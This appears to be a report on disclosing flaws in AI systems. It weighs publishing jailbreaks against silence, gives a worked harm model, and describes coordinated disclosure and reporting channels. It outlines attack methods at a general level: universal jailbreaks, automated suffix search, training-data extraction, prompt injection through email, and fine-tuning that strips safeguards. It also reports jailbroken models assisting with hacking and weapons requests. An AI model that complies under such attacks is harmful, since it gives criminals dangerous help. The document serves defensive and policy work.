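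After allowing for general changes over time, they estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day and that patching a vulnerability the public already knew about removed 0.48. Patching a secret one added 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. In a more detailed analysis, attacks rose sharply when a vulnerability became public and then declined. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but only 16 days if there was one. The researchers concluded that patches helped attackers work out what to exploit.

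The direction of these results is plausible, but their sizes are uncertain. Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted any attacks. The figure of 0.74 is an average of eight comparisons between successive periods. The whole increase comes from the three that end in January 2003, while the other five average roughly zero. One regression links patches for known vulnerabilities with more attacks until the researchers allow for the time since publication. The study also can't show what happens with attacks that criminals keep secret for good, because the sample included only vulnerabilities listed in ICAT, all of which eventually became public.

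A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full disclosure with more limited kinds. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, however, the total number of attacks stayed about the same. They came closer together, and the vulnerability stopped being useful to attackers sooner. Early attacks are the worst kind for a defender who can repair a system quickly, because they arrive before the repair, while a defender who would never have repaired it loses less from the change in timing.

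### Why AI research may help attackers more

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them, also drawing on computer security, pointed out that software researchers often delay publication for only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe, then at Oxford, thought OpenAI and its critics were both too quick to assume that the lessons of software security applied to AI.

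Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers and defenders would each have known anyway, and what each can do with the information. Attackers gain most if they are skilled enough to use a discovery but not skilled enough to make it, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders gain most if they didn't already know about the problem, a good solution exists, and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software vulnerabilities tend to meet the last two conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the vulnerability completely, and computers can install it automatically.

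Publishing research on AI misuse often does badly by the same criteria, because the misuse exploits people's ordinary habits. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognize one another by voice, and nobody can patch that without making telephones much less useful. Software that detects AI output may not solve the problem either. Grover's developers, who built it to generate fake news articles, used a detector to discard the articles it recognized and found that the rest were harder to detect, at least until the detector had trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe also expect large technology companies to discover many of these findings for themselves, in which case publication tells the main defenders little. They tentatively conclude that in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research does more harm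 than good to security.

Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly writing about AI as a weapon, whereas a jailbreak is a weakness in an AI product, so some of their argument is less relevant here. The developer of a hosted chatbot can easily get a repair to every user but often can't remove the cause. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't do either. Open-weight models resemble a case they cite from 2003, when a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The researcher knew of no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys, and somebody would have had to change the locks building by building.

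Shevlane and Dafoe also want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make about publishing. They reject the common argument that a paper does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing, or because it adds only a little to what is already in print. If everybody reasons this way, the field can publish something dangerous in small steps without anyone feeling responsible. Their approach would rule out the LessWrong researcher's defence that an outline of a jailbreak was safe to post because the techniques were not new. It would still allow the defence that criminals could easily have found the jailbreak without reading any research.

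### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. A researcher finds a jailbreak, and we count the harm from it over the next 24 months. There is a 0.2 chance that attackers already have it, in which case they do 10 units of harm a month until the developer learns of it.

If the researcher stays silent, the expected harm is 0.2 × 10 × 24 = 48 units.

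If the researcher publishes immediately, many people use the jailbreak before the developer can respond, and they do 40 units of harm in the first month. A complete fix then ends the harm, so the total is 40. If variations of the jailbreak still work after the fix, attackers do another 3 units a month for 23 months, and the total is 109.

If the researcher tells the developer privately and publishes three months later, the expected harm during the repair is 0.2 × 10 × 3 = 6 units. The total stays at 6 if the fix is complete, but an incomplete fix adds 3 units a month for the remaining 21 months, bringing the total to 69.

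Publishing after a private repair is far better than silence if the repair is complete (6 against 48) and clearly worse if it is incomplete (69 against 48). When the researcher doesn't know which it will be, publishing after the repair is better than silence if the chance of a complete repair is above one in three.

The other important number is the 0.2, which nobody can measure for a real jailbreak.

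| Chance that attackers have it | Silence | Publish now: complete fix / leaky fix | Publish after 3 months: complete fix / leaky fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12 | 40 / 109 | 1.5 / 64.5 |
| 0.2 | 48 | 40 / 109 | 6 / 69 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 40 / 109 | 15 / 78 |

Publishing a jailbreak with a leaky fix is a serious mistake when attackers probably don't have the jailbreak. If the fix is leaky, delayed publication does less harm than silence only when the chance that attackers have the jailbreak is above 0.3. For immediate publication with a leaky fix, the threshold is about 0.45. With a complete fix, delayed publication is better than silence however small the chance.

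Delayed publication is also better than immediate publication in every row, but only because the developer uses the three months. If the developer ignores the report, the researcher publishes anyway, and a complete fix follows, the total is 6 + 40 = 46 instead of 40. Reporting first adds little to the total even when it fails, so a few bad experiences with vendors don't justify publishing without warning.

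The researcher could also report the jailbreak and never publish it. If the fix is complete, the harm is again 6 units. If the fix is leaky, only attackers who already had the jailbreak can use the leak, so the expected total is 6 + 0.2 × 3 × 21 = 18.6. On these numbers, nearly all the benefit comes from the private report, and publication only adds risk.

That result depends on leaving out everyone except one developer. Suppose the same jailbreak works on a second company's model, with the same chances and harms, and both companies can fix it completely. If the researcher tells only the first company and never publishes, the total harm is 6 + 48 = 54. Publishing after three months without warning the second company gives 6 + (6 + 40) = 52, which is only slightly less. Telling both companies privately gives 12. The sum also leaves out what other researchers learn from publication and whether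 developers would act on private reports if nobody ever published. Those benefits of publishing may be large, but they don't always require the researcher to publish the jailbreak itself.

### How much to publish

Publication comes in degrees, and each degree helps different people.

| What the finder publishes | What attackers gain | What defenders gain |
|---|---|---|
| That an attack exists | A reason to search | Customers can take precautions, and other developers know to test |
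| A general description | A direction to search in, useful mainly to skilled attackers | Researchers can study the cause, and developers can look for similar attacks |
| The full method | Steps that a less skilled attacker can follow | Other developers can reproduce the attack and check their repairs |
| Working code or prompts | An attack that needs almost no skill | Even small teams can test their systems quickly |

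Releasing working attack code is usually the most dangerous form of publication. Rescorla cites research by Browne and colleagues that found fairly few intrusions when only a description of a vulnerability was available, and a dramatic increase once there were tools to exploit it. Shevlane and Dafoe add that code matters most to people with little skill, because experts can reconstruct it from a paper. They also warn that publishing a result without code often leads others to build the tools.

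Language models make it harder to describe an attack without releasing a working exploit. For many jailbreaks, the full method is text that anyone can paste into a chatbot, so publishing the method also publishes the exploit. General descriptions are also riskier than they were in 2020, since an attacker can ask a coding model to fill in the missing steps. Publication now probably helps even some attackers who couldn't have written the code themselves.

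Someone who finds an attack can share more details with the developer than with the public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch in 2026. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing, some of them within hours. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, by the security company Penligent, reports these findings from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, and they didn't seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI says it reproduced the attacks AISI reported and mitigated them. OpenAI received the attacks themselves, while the public learned that they existed and roughly how long they took to find.

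AISI had a similar experience with the previous model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI gave them to test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check how well the final version worked because of a configuration problem. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies describes the same process of finding attacks, reporting them and helping to fix them with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

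These cases look more like the leaky fixes in the worked example than the complete ones. Finding jailbreaks in every round suggests that there are many, although OpenAI may have changed the system between rounds. OpenAI also reports spending over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on a single A100 chip. Some of that work may have come after AISI's tests, so it isn't clear how much the searches missed. With this many jailbreaks available, posting the text of one would give criminals a working attack for a while, and other developers would learn little about the rest.

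Announcing that an attack exists is easier to defend than publishing its details. The announcement warns customers not to rely on the safeguards alone, and it lets outsiders check a company's claims about safety. Criminals learn little from it that they couldn't have guessed, and few of them have the skills of AISI's testers.

AISI publishes more when it has something more general to report. In February 2026 it introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This fits Rescorla's distinction quite well, because every developer can learn something from a new technique, whereas another jailbreak made with a known technique mostly helps the developer whose model it breaks. But a new technique is also the most valuable thing a skilled attacker could read. Whether AISI was right to publish therefore depends on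 how many developers could use the technique to strengthen their defences before attackers used it.

### Hiding a defence

A developer who wants to keep an attack secret may also want to keep its own defences secret. Kerckhoffs's principle is that security should not depend on this kind of secrecy, but secrecy could still help somewhat. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much a defender loses by revealing only whether an image classifier has any defence against adversarial examples.

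The study examined attackers who can't query the target, so they prepare their altered images on a substitute model, which can be defended or undefended. The team tested nine published attacks on images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections, using 18 models as substitutes and another 163 as targets. On average, attacks worked better when the substitute and target were both defended or both undefended. Defended CIFAR-10 models mislabelled 12.3% of images without any attack. One attack, VNI-FGSM, raised this to 15.7% when prepared on an undefended substitute and 29.5% when prepared on a defended one.

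Fenaux and colleagues then treated the choice as a game. In one version, a Nash game, the two sides choose without seeing each other's decision. In the other, a Stackelberg game, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. These are the error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

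A defender who must reveal the choice should pick a defended model. The attacker then prepares on a defended substitute and causes errors on 36.41% of images. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by using an undefended model about 21.5% of the time, at random. The attacker then causes errors on 36.07% of images with either substitute:

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 ≈ 0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 ≈ 36.07.

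Keeping the choice secret therefore gains the defender 0.34 percentage points in this case. Revealing it made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, revealing the choice made the defender worse off by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

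Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security. In their game it does, but the harm is small and arises because the open defender has to settle on one kind of model and announce it. A defender could publish the odds, 21.5% to 78.5%, and hide only which model is answering at the moment. The attacker would still do no better than 36.07%, because the odds were chosen to make both substitutes equally good. This is close to Kerckhoffs's recommendation of a public design and a small secret that changes often. A company that always defends its model, as most would, gains nothing from secrecy in this game, because a sensible attacker would assume the model is defended.

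Real attackers may not be so sensible, and secrecy would help more against someone who prepared on the wrong kind of model. The gap between 15.7% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10 gives an idea of how much. Knowing the details of a defence may also help an attacker more than knowing that one exists, and the details did help Nasr and colleagues against MELON. Fenaux and colleagues looked only at image classifiers, so we can't infer from their figures how much a chatbot developer would gain by concealing its filters.

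Their study also contains a good argument for publishing attacks. Earlier tests of these attacks had used only undefended substitutes, which made defended models look safer than they were. On CIFAR-10, the strongest attack using an undefended substitute added 4.6 percentage points to a defended model's error rate, while the strongest using a defended substitute added 17.2 points. If attackers had discovered this and kept it private, the people who relied on those models would have kept trusting the lower figure.

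## Coordinated disclosure and the assumptions that fail for machine learning

Someone who finds an attack and wants it fixed will usually do best to tell the developer first. Over about 30 years, the computer security industry has turned this advice into a routine with forms, deadlines and a public catalogue. The routine suits faults in ordinary programs, but some of its steps work poorly for trained models, while others apply almost unchanged.

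### From discovery to public notice

Suppose a researcher finds that an unusual request makes a company's web server reveal its passwords. The researcher privately tells the company which version of the software is running and what triggers the fault. The company's security staff then triage the report, which means they try to repeat the attack, look for its cause and decide how urgent it is. They may rate its severity from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), based on how hard the attack is and how much damage it can do.

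The vulnerability then usually gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE manages. Spring and colleagues explain why the number matters. Security scanners typically work out which version of a program a computer is running and look up the CVE entries for that version. When US government rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in a national database, which accepts only entries with a CVE number. Many organizations will never check for a vulnerability that has no number.

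The researcher keeps the flaw secret while the company's programmers write a patch. This embargo often lasts 90 days, although the two sides can agree on another period. The company then releases the patch with a notice listing the affected versions, customers install the patch, and the researcher is free to publish. If the patch is late, the researcher may publish anyway.

When a vulnerability affects several companies' products, a company that publishes early can expose the others. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can take a single report, inform all the affected companies and arrange a common publication date. CERT/CC does this through its online platform, VINCE. Newer systems for reporting AI flaws follow the same pattern, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*.

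Coordinated disclosure works best when the vulnerability has an owner, other people can reproduce it, the owner can remove it, nobody else finds it in the meantime, and the patch reaches the people at risk. By 2018, researchers who studied the misuse of AI were asking whether this process would suit AI systems. They asked who should receive a warning, how long before publication, and what would count as a patch. They also asked whether people should simply presume that AI systems are vulnerable, which might make private warnings unnecessary.

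### Whose vulnerability it is

Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses, was clearly responsible for the vulnerability that became CVE-2019-20634. Its product wrote a spam score into each message's headers, the technical information that mail programs normally hide. An attacker who collected enough scores could train a copy of Proofpoint's model, study it, and write emails that would score better. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* cites slides from a 2019 security conference and a public code repository, and NIST published the entry on 30 March 2020. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020), whose title transposes two digits, mentions no private warning, so it is unclear whether the company knew of the attack before the conference presentation.

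Proofpoint rated the severity at 3.7 out of 10. It pointed out that the score came from an older spam engine, which the vast majority of customers combined with a newer one, and that it updated its spam rules every five minutes. It advised customers to change a setting so that their systems would stop sending scores back to outsiders in bounced messages, and told them they could also remove the scores from headers altogether. These changes protected only the customers who made them, and Proofpoint did not announce a repaired model.

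In other cases there is no obvious company to tell. In 2020 CERT/CC also published a notice that attackers can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers. Gradient descent is the standard way to train neural networks, and it works by repeatedly adjusting a model's parameters a little to reduce its errors. Spring and colleagues worked out what would happen if this weakness had a CVE number. Under the CVE rules, a product's owner can establish that something is a vulnerability, but no company or standards body owns gradient descent. Insecure products also get separate numbers if there is a secure way to build them, and share one number if there isn't. Since nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, one number would have covered practically every neural network in use.

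The CVSS score would have been 10.0, the maximum, because the system assumes a reasonable worst case and an attack on a car's model could cause a crash. The Proofpoint attack also fools a classifier but scored 3.7, which suggests that the maximum reflects the lack of a particular product to assess more than the danger.

CERT/CC's analysts disagreed about whether to give the weakness a CVE number. Read literally, the rules called for one. Several analysts preferred to list the weakness in a separate catalogue of general types of mistake, partly because many organizations require staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE number, and nobody could fix this. Spring and colleagues left the question open.

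Even when a model has an owner, its maker and its user may disagree about whether it has a flaw. For example, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues attacked Magika, which identifies file types in Gmail. Magika's developers had warned that they did not design it to withstand attacks, and had invited people to send them adversarial examples, but Gmail relied on it anyway. By the developers' description, misreading an altered file was a flaw in Gmail, not in Magika. Google owned both, so it could decide what to do, but two separate companies might each have told the finder to talk to the other.

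*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes settling such questions in advance. Each developer would publish an extended model card, which states what the system is for and which known weaknesses the developer does not expect to fix in the next year. Finders would report unexpected behaviour that conflicts with the card. Under ordinary coordinated disclosure, a finder whose report the developer rejects can do little except go public. The proposal would let the finder appeal to an independent panel, which could examine confidential data that the finder is not allowed to see.

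A developer could avoid most reports by writing a narrow card. Cattell and colleagues address this with a "common use" clause: if enough customers use a model for some purpose, the card covers that purpose even if the developer didn't plan for it. But they don't set the threshold, and the developer would usually hold the figures needed to apply it. The scheme also suits some models better than others. Cattell and colleagues note that Mistral's card is too sparse for it, because the company released a base model for other people to build on.

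### Repeating the attack

A security team that repeats the steps in a report on ordinary software can usually expect to see the same fault each time. But a language model normally picks its words partly at random, so a prompt may work once and then fail. If a jailbreak succeeds on 5% of attempts, a team that tries it 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing it fail every time, and may reject a genuine report. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the team needs 59 attempts. For a jailbreak that works 1% of the time, it needs 299. A report should therefore give the success rate and the number of attempts as well as the prompt.

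Developers also have to distinguish flaws from ordinary errors, such as a spam filter occasionally missing an email. Cattell and colleagues think that even thousands of missed emails may only call for more training data, while an easy way to get past the filter deserves a report. They also warn that a finder can select examples that make a sound system look bad, and that a developer can reject a valid report on statistical grounds that no outsider can check.

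Disclosure is particularly difficult for hosted models because the developer can change them at any time. Customers often can't see which version they are using, and the finder can no longer demonstrate a flaw after it is repaired. Cattell and colleagues want developers to keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them automatically on later versions, because retraining can bring a flaw back. This is probably the easiest part of their proposal to adopt, since a company can do it alone, but the saved examples can miss other inputs that trigger the same flaw.

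### Blocking an exploit without removing its cause

The best-documented case is a 2023 attack on ChatGPT, whose disclosure closely followed the ordinary routine. On 11 July, Milad Nasr of Google DeepMind noticed that a kind of repetitive request made the chatbot behave strangely. On 31 July the team compared the output with a public dataset and realized that ChatGPT was reciting its training data. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August, waited 90 days, and published on 28 November. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team recovered more than 10,000 training examples for about $200 in queries. The team's own account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, says that some of the output included real contact details.

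The same account explains why patching this exploit would not fix the vulnerability. OpenAI could train the model to refuse the repetitive request, or add a filter that blocks it. But the model would still have memorized a lot of text, and other unusual inputs might make it stop behaving like a chatbot and output some of it. The 2023 paper described one attack of this kind on ChatGPT. The 2025 conference version, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* by Nasr, Rando and colleagues, describes two, which together recovered thousands of training examples from popular commercial models. The 90 days gave OpenAI time to block one attack, but removing the memorized text would have been a much larger job.

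Google deployed a more general defence for Gmail. The researchers, most of them Google employees, got the Gmail team's permission before testing the attack on the live service and sent malicious files only to their own accounts. They give no dates for these steps, but the defence was in use by the time the paper appeared in 2025.

Finding that defence took several attempts. Retraining alone was not enough. An attack prepared on one retrained copy of the model still worked 35% of the time with 10 bytes changed, and attackers who trained more copies did much better. The team also tried training the model to resist altered files, but this reduced its accuracy on normal files from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% for 15 bytes. Even a small drop matters for a service with as many users as Gmail.

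The defence that Google adopted scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of the encryption method AES. Attackers can still practise on the public version of Magika, but they don't know what bytes Gmail's version receives. The researchers write that none of the paper's attacks still works on Gmail, but they concede that an attacker who stole the private model, or who could make a very large number of attempts, might succeed. They aimed only to make the model strong enough that it would no longer be the weakest part of Gmail's defences, which may be enough for a model that works alongside other checks.

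Prompt injection can fit the ordinary disclosure process better than a jailbreak does, because much of the harm depends on the software around the model. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, text in an email could make the assistant leak a company's data without the user clicking on anything. Aim Security, which found the vulnerability, told Microsoft early in 2025. Microsoft fixed the vulnerability on its own servers, and it became public in June as CVE-2025-32711.

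CERT/CC likewise treated a prompt injection in PandasAI, a tool for asking questions about data in plain language, as a software vulnerability. The injection let an attacker run code of their choice, so CERT/CC's February 2025 notice appears in the same list as one about faulty disk-management software. Engineers can restrict where an assistant sends data or what code it runs without first making the model immune to planted instructions. The model may still obey them, but it can do less damage.

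### How long to keep the secret

An embargo is useful only while attackers don't know the secret. In the ChatGPT case, part of the secret was public before the embargo began. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report that several independent researchers found the same exploit in early August 2023, and they cite a Twitter post about it. The researchers didn't realize that the strange output it produced was training data. OpenAI received the draft paper about four weeks later.

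*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) is a similar case, because Finlayson and colleagues found the same vulnerability at about the same time. Before publishing the paper, the researchers made sure that the affected products had mitigations. They also sent advance copies to other companies whose models might be vulnerable, even where they could not confirm that the attack worked. Two cases are too few to show how often rediscovery happens, especially since we know of them only because the second finders spoke up. But they suggest that 90 days can be a long time to wait when an attack is simple to find.

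A developer who can block an exploit with a filter may need only a few days. If the repair requires a new model, 90 days may be too short, and if nobody knows how to remove the cause, there is no obvious date to stop waiting and publish. *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) shows one way to deal with this. It describes how harmless-looking examples can undo a model's safeguards through fine-tuning services, which let customers train a company's model further on their own examples. The researchers first told OpenAI on 17 January 2025 and filed a formal report on 23 January. OpenAI paid them a bounty on 21 February, 35 days after the first message.

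OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed that they understood the vulnerability and gave permission to publish. Neither company's statement mentions a fix. Ending an embargo at this point would be odd in ordinary software, but it makes some sense here. The researchers wanted to forewarn other companies with fine-tuning services, which would not have known about the vulnerability while everyone waited for a complete repair. Attackers can read the same warning, however, and the vendors' consent does not remove that risk, because it also falls on other companies and the public.

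Spring and colleagues described how the clash they predicted between machine-learning and security customs might happen. Researchers would post an attack on a widely used product on the preprint site arXiv, and it would get a CVE number overnight. The product's security staff would then face a public vulnerability they had not had time to fix. Spring and colleagues could not predict which community would change its habits.

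In the cases above, researchers who attacked commercial language models followed the security custom of warning the companies before publishing. The review by Lent and colleagues showed that they are not typical of the field. The predicted clash has also had few chances to occur, because attacks on models have rarely received CVE numbers. Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems by 2024, one of them Proofpoint's. They missed at least one. Spring and colleagues cite an entry for a flaw in Apple's Face ID, which Apple fixed by improving its models.

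### Copies that a fix does not reach

When OpenAI fixes ChatGPT, its customers get the fix without installing anything, but the same model may also run on another company's computers. When the ChatGPT attack became public, a journalist for The Decoder tried it on OpenAI's service and on the copy of GPT-3.5 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, the Azure copy still produced random text, while OpenAI's did not. The journalist couldn't tell whether the text came from the training data, so the test is only weak evidence that the fix had not reached Azure.

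The problem is much worse with an open-weight model, because its maker can't alter or recall copies that people have already downloaded and may not know who has them. The researchers who attacked ChatGPT also extracted training data from open models, and sent drafts to the makers of GPT-Neo, Falcon, RedPajama, Mistral and LLaMA. Those developers could use the findings when they trained their next models, but they couldn't remove memorized text from the copies that other people already held.

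A weakness spreads further when models are built from other models. Spring and colleagues discuss a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hid its wearer from two popular systems for detecting people in images. One had been available since 2016, and programmers had made several versions of the other in different software frameworks. No list existed of the products that used either system, so a coordinator would not have known whom to warn privately, and any announcement wide enough to reach all the users would also have reached attackers.

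An embargo can still help if it gives someone time to prepare a defense. Companies that host an open-weight model for customers could add a filter before the attack becomes public. Other operators can change the conditions the model operates in once they know about the problem. For the T-shirt, Spring and colleagues suggest using infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one, or requiring everyone on the site to wear a uniform.

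Coordinated disclosure depends on the operator wanting the attack to fail. A shop owner who uses a person detector wants it to work, and so has reason to act on a warning. A criminal who runs an open-weight chatbot to get forbidden instructions will ignore any advice to strengthen its safeguards. Disclosure can therefore do some good when outsiders attack an open-weight model that somebody else is running, but it can do almost nothing about a jailbreak that the model's own operator uses.

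Google stopped using the public copy of Magika in Gmail, which protects Gmail's users but not others who rely on the public version. To help these other users, the researchers released the code for their defence but not for the attack, although anyone who wants to use the defence has to collect their own training data. The researchers note that the attack uses published techniques, so withholding its code will delay a skilled attacker more than stop one.

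Open-weight models have one advantage for disclosure. A downloaded file never changes, so people can repeat a reported attack on the same model years later. With a hosted model, the developer can fix the flaw for everyone within hours, but outsiders may be unable to confirm what was wrong or whether the fix worked.

### One attack on many developers

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published a method that automatically searches for text that gets a chatbot to comply with a forbidden request when added to it. They ran the search on open-weight models, where they could inspect the parameters, and the text they found also worked on several companies' commercial chatbots. Before publishing, they told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies could block the strings the researchers had found, but anyone could run the search again and get new ones.

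A published attack can be adapted to a different kind of system, as this method later was. For the attack on Gmail, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues used largely the same search, adapted to choose bytes within a file. Nobody could have listed Gmail's security team as an affected party in 2023, because the method was then a way of attacking chatbots. Publication led to a better defence for Gmail here, but a criminal could have made the same adaptation.

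Zou and colleagues contacted the companies themselves. A finder in the same position today may still have to, because developers do not pass reports on to one another by default, as Longpre and colleagues point out. Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form. A finder with limited time may well tell only the largest companies, although the smaller ones are probably the least likely to find the attack without help.

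CERT/CC has started to publish notices about jailbreaks, as it does for software vulnerabilities. On 30 January 2025 it published one about a jailbreak of a single model, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*. On 25 April it published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which covers attacks that worked on several companies' services. This is a more manageable task than the one it took on in 2020 with a notice about gradient descent, which concerned nearly every neural network and had no natural recipient. When a notice is about a particular jailbreak, the owners of the affected services can test it and reply.

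AI developers' replies to vulnerability reports are less useful to customers than the replies software companies give. CERT/CC included a statement from DeepSeek that ended with a promise to keep improving the model's protection, which gives customers nothing to check. A software company would normally name the version that fixed the problem, so that customers could check whether they had it. The developer of a hosted model could at least state the date it blocked the reported prompts and how often they had worked before and after.

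Telling more companies also increases the risk of a leak. If a coordinator informs 20 companies and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the attack, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That risk may be acceptable if most of the 20 can block the attack during the embargo. It is harder to justify if they can only acknowledge the report, because telling them then adds little protection.

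Public notices can still be useful when there is no patch. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, says that too many organizations adopt AI systems without knowing that they are vulnerable. If a company learns from a notice that a jailbreak works on the model behind its chatbot, it can keep the chatbot away from confidential data, even if the developer does nothing.

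### Which steps carry over

For a hosted model, the first and last steps of coordinated disclosure work almost as they do for ordinary software. The finder knows which company to tell, the company can act on the report, and a public notice can warn everyone else. A coordinator can also do much the same job if the report concerns a specific attack on identifiable products. A prompt injection that steals data or runs code can often go through the whole process, including a CVE number and a fix.

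Triage, CVE numbering and the embargo need to change for machine learning. Triage should measure how often an attack works, and the company should keep the test to run on later models. A CVE number is most useful when it refers to a named product, and for a hosted model the entry needs dates instead of version numbers. How long the embargo lasts should depend on what the developers can do with the time. Ninety days is a reasonable limit if they are retraining a model, but too long if they have already blocked the exploit and other companies need the warning.

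Machine learning often has no equivalent of a software patch. Developers can block a known jailbreak or a known way of extracting memorized text, but they usually can't remove the cause, so the notice should make clear whether they have blocked the attack or removed the cause. Open-weight models also lack automatic updates. The finder can warn the maker, the companies that host the model and eventually the public, but downloaded copies will stay vulnerable for as long as people use them.

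## Where AI flaws can be reported, and who is told

To follow coordinated disclosure, a researcher must first find someone to tell. How hard this is in late 2026 depends on the flaw. Someone who discovers a way into other people's ChatGPT accounts can write to OpenAI's security staff and might earn tens of thousands of dollars. The staff aim to acknowledge reports within three working days (OpenAI, 2025). There are fewer places to report a universal jailbreak that works on several companies' models, and some of those companies don't want such reports at all.

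### The search for an address

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a secrecy agreement. Anthropic also has an open programme for jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programmes they have.

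Google says fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and could mark a reply as unsafe, but they couldn't describe the method that produced it and got no acknowledgement. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. A developer can use a report to block an attack even if Google is right that the underlying weakness takes years to remove.

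SpaceXAI asks people to report flaws by email. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak with screenshots of the results, including partly blacked-out instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability gives developers a reason to leave such reports unanswered. An understaffed safety team could also explain the lack of a personal reply, and one email isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

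Anthropic opened a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks in May 2025, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic offered no money but promised to reply within seven days if the jailbreak worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't mention the form, and they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak that yields weapons information, so the form may no longer be open.

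In their June 2026 FLARE-AI paper, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. AI developers run four of them, and the others belong to CERT/CC, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, MITRE, 0DIN and four organizations that keep public records of AI failures. Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organizations. OpenAI's form for security vulnerabilities has 7 fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a collection of attacks on AI systems, has 53.

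A short form encourages people to report, but it can leave the developer without enough information to repeat the attack. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and whether the person used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

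The figure of nine out of 12 is less encouraging than it sounds for someone with a jailbreak, because the forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that allow public disclosure are for security vulnerabilities, and the survey doesn't include the secret biology bounties. Longpre and colleagues also looked at the forms in 2025 and early 2026, before OpenAI announced its safety bounty and Anthropic opened its programme for Fable 5.

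### One report for several recipients

FLARE-AI grew out of *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and 33 co-authors. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes that paper's proposals. Researchers would use a standard report to identify the system, explain how to reproduce the flaw, name the policy it violates and state how often the bad output appears. Developers would accept anonymous reports, promise not to take legal action against testers who follow published rules, and extend their bounties beyond security to other safety and trustworthiness flaws.

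The paper also proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center. Its staff would pass each report to everyone affected, from suppliers of training data to makers of apps, and decide how long to keep sensitive reports from the public. They would also handle requests for more time. Finding everyone affected would be difficult, because companies often build a model into a product without saying so.

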